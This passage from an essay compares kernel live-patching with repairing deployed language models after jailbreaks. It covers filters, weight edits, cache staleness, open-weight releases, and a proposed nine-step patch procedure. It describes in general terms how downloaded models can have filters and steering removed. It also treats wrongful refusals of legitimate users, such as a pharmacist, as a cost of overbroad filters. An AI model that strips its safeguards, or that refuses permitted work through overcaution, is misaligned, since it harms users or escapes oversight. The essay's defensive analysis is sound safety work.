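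After a rollback, the restored model could use results that the withdrawn version may have left in a shared cache. A rollback also cannot take back answers the faulty version has already given. If that version gave someone a recipe, or told a pharmacist's colleague the wrong dose, the developer can only try to contact them.

A developer cannot roll back or patch weights that other people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, offering it through its own apps and promising the full weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can now run the model independently. If someone reports a jailbreak, Moonshot can put a new filter in front of its own service and publish corrected weights, but it cannot change the copies on other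 people's machines, which will keep working.

Linux vendors can't force anyone to install a patch either, but administrators usually have a reason to install one because they are the ones at risk if they don't. Someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it wants the fault to stay. That person can also remove a filter, a prefix or a steering vector that came with the model, and can retrain the weights.

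The maker's best chance to act is therefore before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. This is far broader than a patch, because removing the knowledge affects defenders as well as attackers. A filter can block one jailbreak and leave the model's knowledge intact for defenders.

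### Several patches at once

Livepatch keeps a list of the installed versions of each patched function. According to the Linux kernel documentation, disabling a patch sends calls to the version from the previous patch, or to the original if no other patch remains. Patches to unrelated functions usually don't affect each other.

Separate filters in front of a model behave almost as well. If *k* filters wrongly block shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₖ of harmless requests, together they block at most

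*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

If twenty filters each wrongly block one request in 10,000, together they wrongly block at most one in 500, however much they overlap. Removing one filter doesn't change what the others block. But the combined rate is an average over all requests. If many of the filters concern poisons, a pharmacist's questions may set off several of them, while questions about algebra set off none.

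Developers tend to retrain one filter instead of adding another, as Anthropic did in June. Retraining uses less compute and resembles a cumulative patch, but the sum above no longer applies, because new training examples can change the filter's decision on any input. To withdraw one repair, the developer has to retrain the filter without that repair's examples.

Weight edits interfere with one another. Each new ROME edit sets its own value exactly but can shift the values that all earlier edits set. In the two-number example, a second edit, to the key (0.6, 0.8), would shift the new value for (1, 0) by 60% of the change it makes at its own key. Calculating all the edits together lets the software balance them, which is consistent with MEMIT's better results with a single batch.

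Patches of different kinds can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's probes read the main model's activations, so a weight edit or steering vector that shifts those activations may change what the probes flag. Someone who retrains the model has to check every probe, prefix and steering vector fitted to the old weights. Kernel developers have a similar task when they build a live patch for a new kernel. Livepatch rejects the patch if it cannot find a function by name, but a steering vector of the right length will load without an error even if it no longer has the intended effect on the model.

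### Callers and weights

The analogy with live patching is weakest in predicting side effects. A reviewer can search the kernel's source for everything that calls a function, but there is no equivalent search for everything that depends on a weight. In a layer that every token passes through, the same weight helps compute answers about atropine, algebra and the Space Needle. A steering direction likewise changes activations that later layers use for many purposes.

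People who maintain large programs may think this overstates what software patching guarantees, and they have good evidence. A list of a function's callers would not reveal the deadlock caused by a changed lock order. Gupta and colleagues proved that no general test can tell whether a live update is valid, and Anthropic had trouble untangling three ordinary changes to Claude Code. On this view, models have the same problem as software, only more severely.

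Research on stale caches supports part of this view. An update to one layer of a model can affect every later layer without necessarily changing the answer. In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested 72 kinds of adapter update on small Qwen models to see how much of the old cache they had to recompute before the output closely matched that of a fresh run. They could keep the whole cache in 37 cases, but had to recompute some of the affected layers in 18 and all of them in 17.

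They also derived a condition for when leftovers are harmless. Replace the stale layers one at a time, measure how far each replacement moves the scores for the next token, and add up the distances to get *T*. If the gap between the two highest scores is *γ*, the model will choose the same top-scoring token whenever

*T* < *γ*/2.

So a change can be diffuse in principle and still leave most answers unchanged. But calculating *T* requires running the updated model on the prompt, and the result applies to that prompt. When the top two scores are nearly equal, as they may be when refusing and complying are about equally likely, even a tiny change can reverse their order.

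A small change to software often has a boundary that someone can check, even though large software, like a language model, can surprise its makers and comes with no complete list of side effects. For the name-length repair, a reviewer can establish in minutes that the function treats every name of up to 64 bytes as before. Arnold and Kaashoek's security patches suggest that repairs simple enough to apply without extra code are common in a kernel. Nobody has a method that gives a comparably broad and useful boundary for an ungated change to a chatbot's weights or activations. That is a large practical difference, even if one calls it a difference of degree.

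A patch has a boundary again when a gate controls it. The useful comparison is therefore between patches with a checkable boundary and patches without one, and some kernel patches, such as a change in lock order, belong in the second group. A gate's boundary is still less informative than the 64-byte limit, because a programmer can tell from the limit which names it affects, while the pharmacist has to send his question to find out whether the patch applies to it.

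### A procedure assembled from the cases

No developer has published a complete procedure of this kind, but most of the parts exist somewhere.

| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the jailbreak, try variants and rate the danger | OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI reported | CNAS wants government testers to do this independently; Anthropic's severity scale is a draft |
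| 2. Declare which requests the patch may affect, before training it | | Usama and Qadir's fingerprinted declaration |
| 3. Patch a filter first and leave the weights for a later release | Anthropic and OpenAI both repaired deployed models this way | |
| 4. Train on generated variants, then test on attacks from another source | Anthropic generates training attacks, and outside testers attack the result | keep one source of attacks out of training for every patch |
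| 5. Replay old jailbreaks and run both versions on the same real requests | OpenAI replays old jailbreaks, and separately replays conversations to test new models | count individual answers that get worse, as well as averages |
| 6. Test harmless questions close to the fault, and rare groups such as pharmacists | some tests for over-refusal | PatchBench's matched questions; a published rate of wrongful refusals for each patch |
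| 7. Save the old version, switch between requests and keep old cached results away from the new version | vLLM and SGLang have the controls | Song and colleagues' version label in shared caches |
| 8. Release to a small share of users with a rule for stopping | routine at Netflix; Anthropic has promised gradual release for some Claude Code changes | apply it to every jailbreak patch that can safely wait |
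| 9. Tell users when the filter acts, and invite outsiders to attack again | Anthropic announces fallbacks; AISI has retested OpenAI's safeguards | a deadline for each repair, and public repair times |

Steps 2 and 6 help the pharmacist most, but they are mostly proposals. They take fairly few resources compared with training a new filter. Developers may still skip them because the press covers missed jailbreaks but rarely reports a wrongly refused question about atropine.

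A dangerous universal jailbreak leaves no time to follow all these steps in order. The developer might first turn on a deliberately overbroad filter everywhere at once, then use steps 4 to 6 to narrow it. Anthropic's biology filter followed a similar course between June and August, though not in an emergency. The developer could also set a date for replacing the emergency filter, because users such as the pharmacist can't wait months for an answer.
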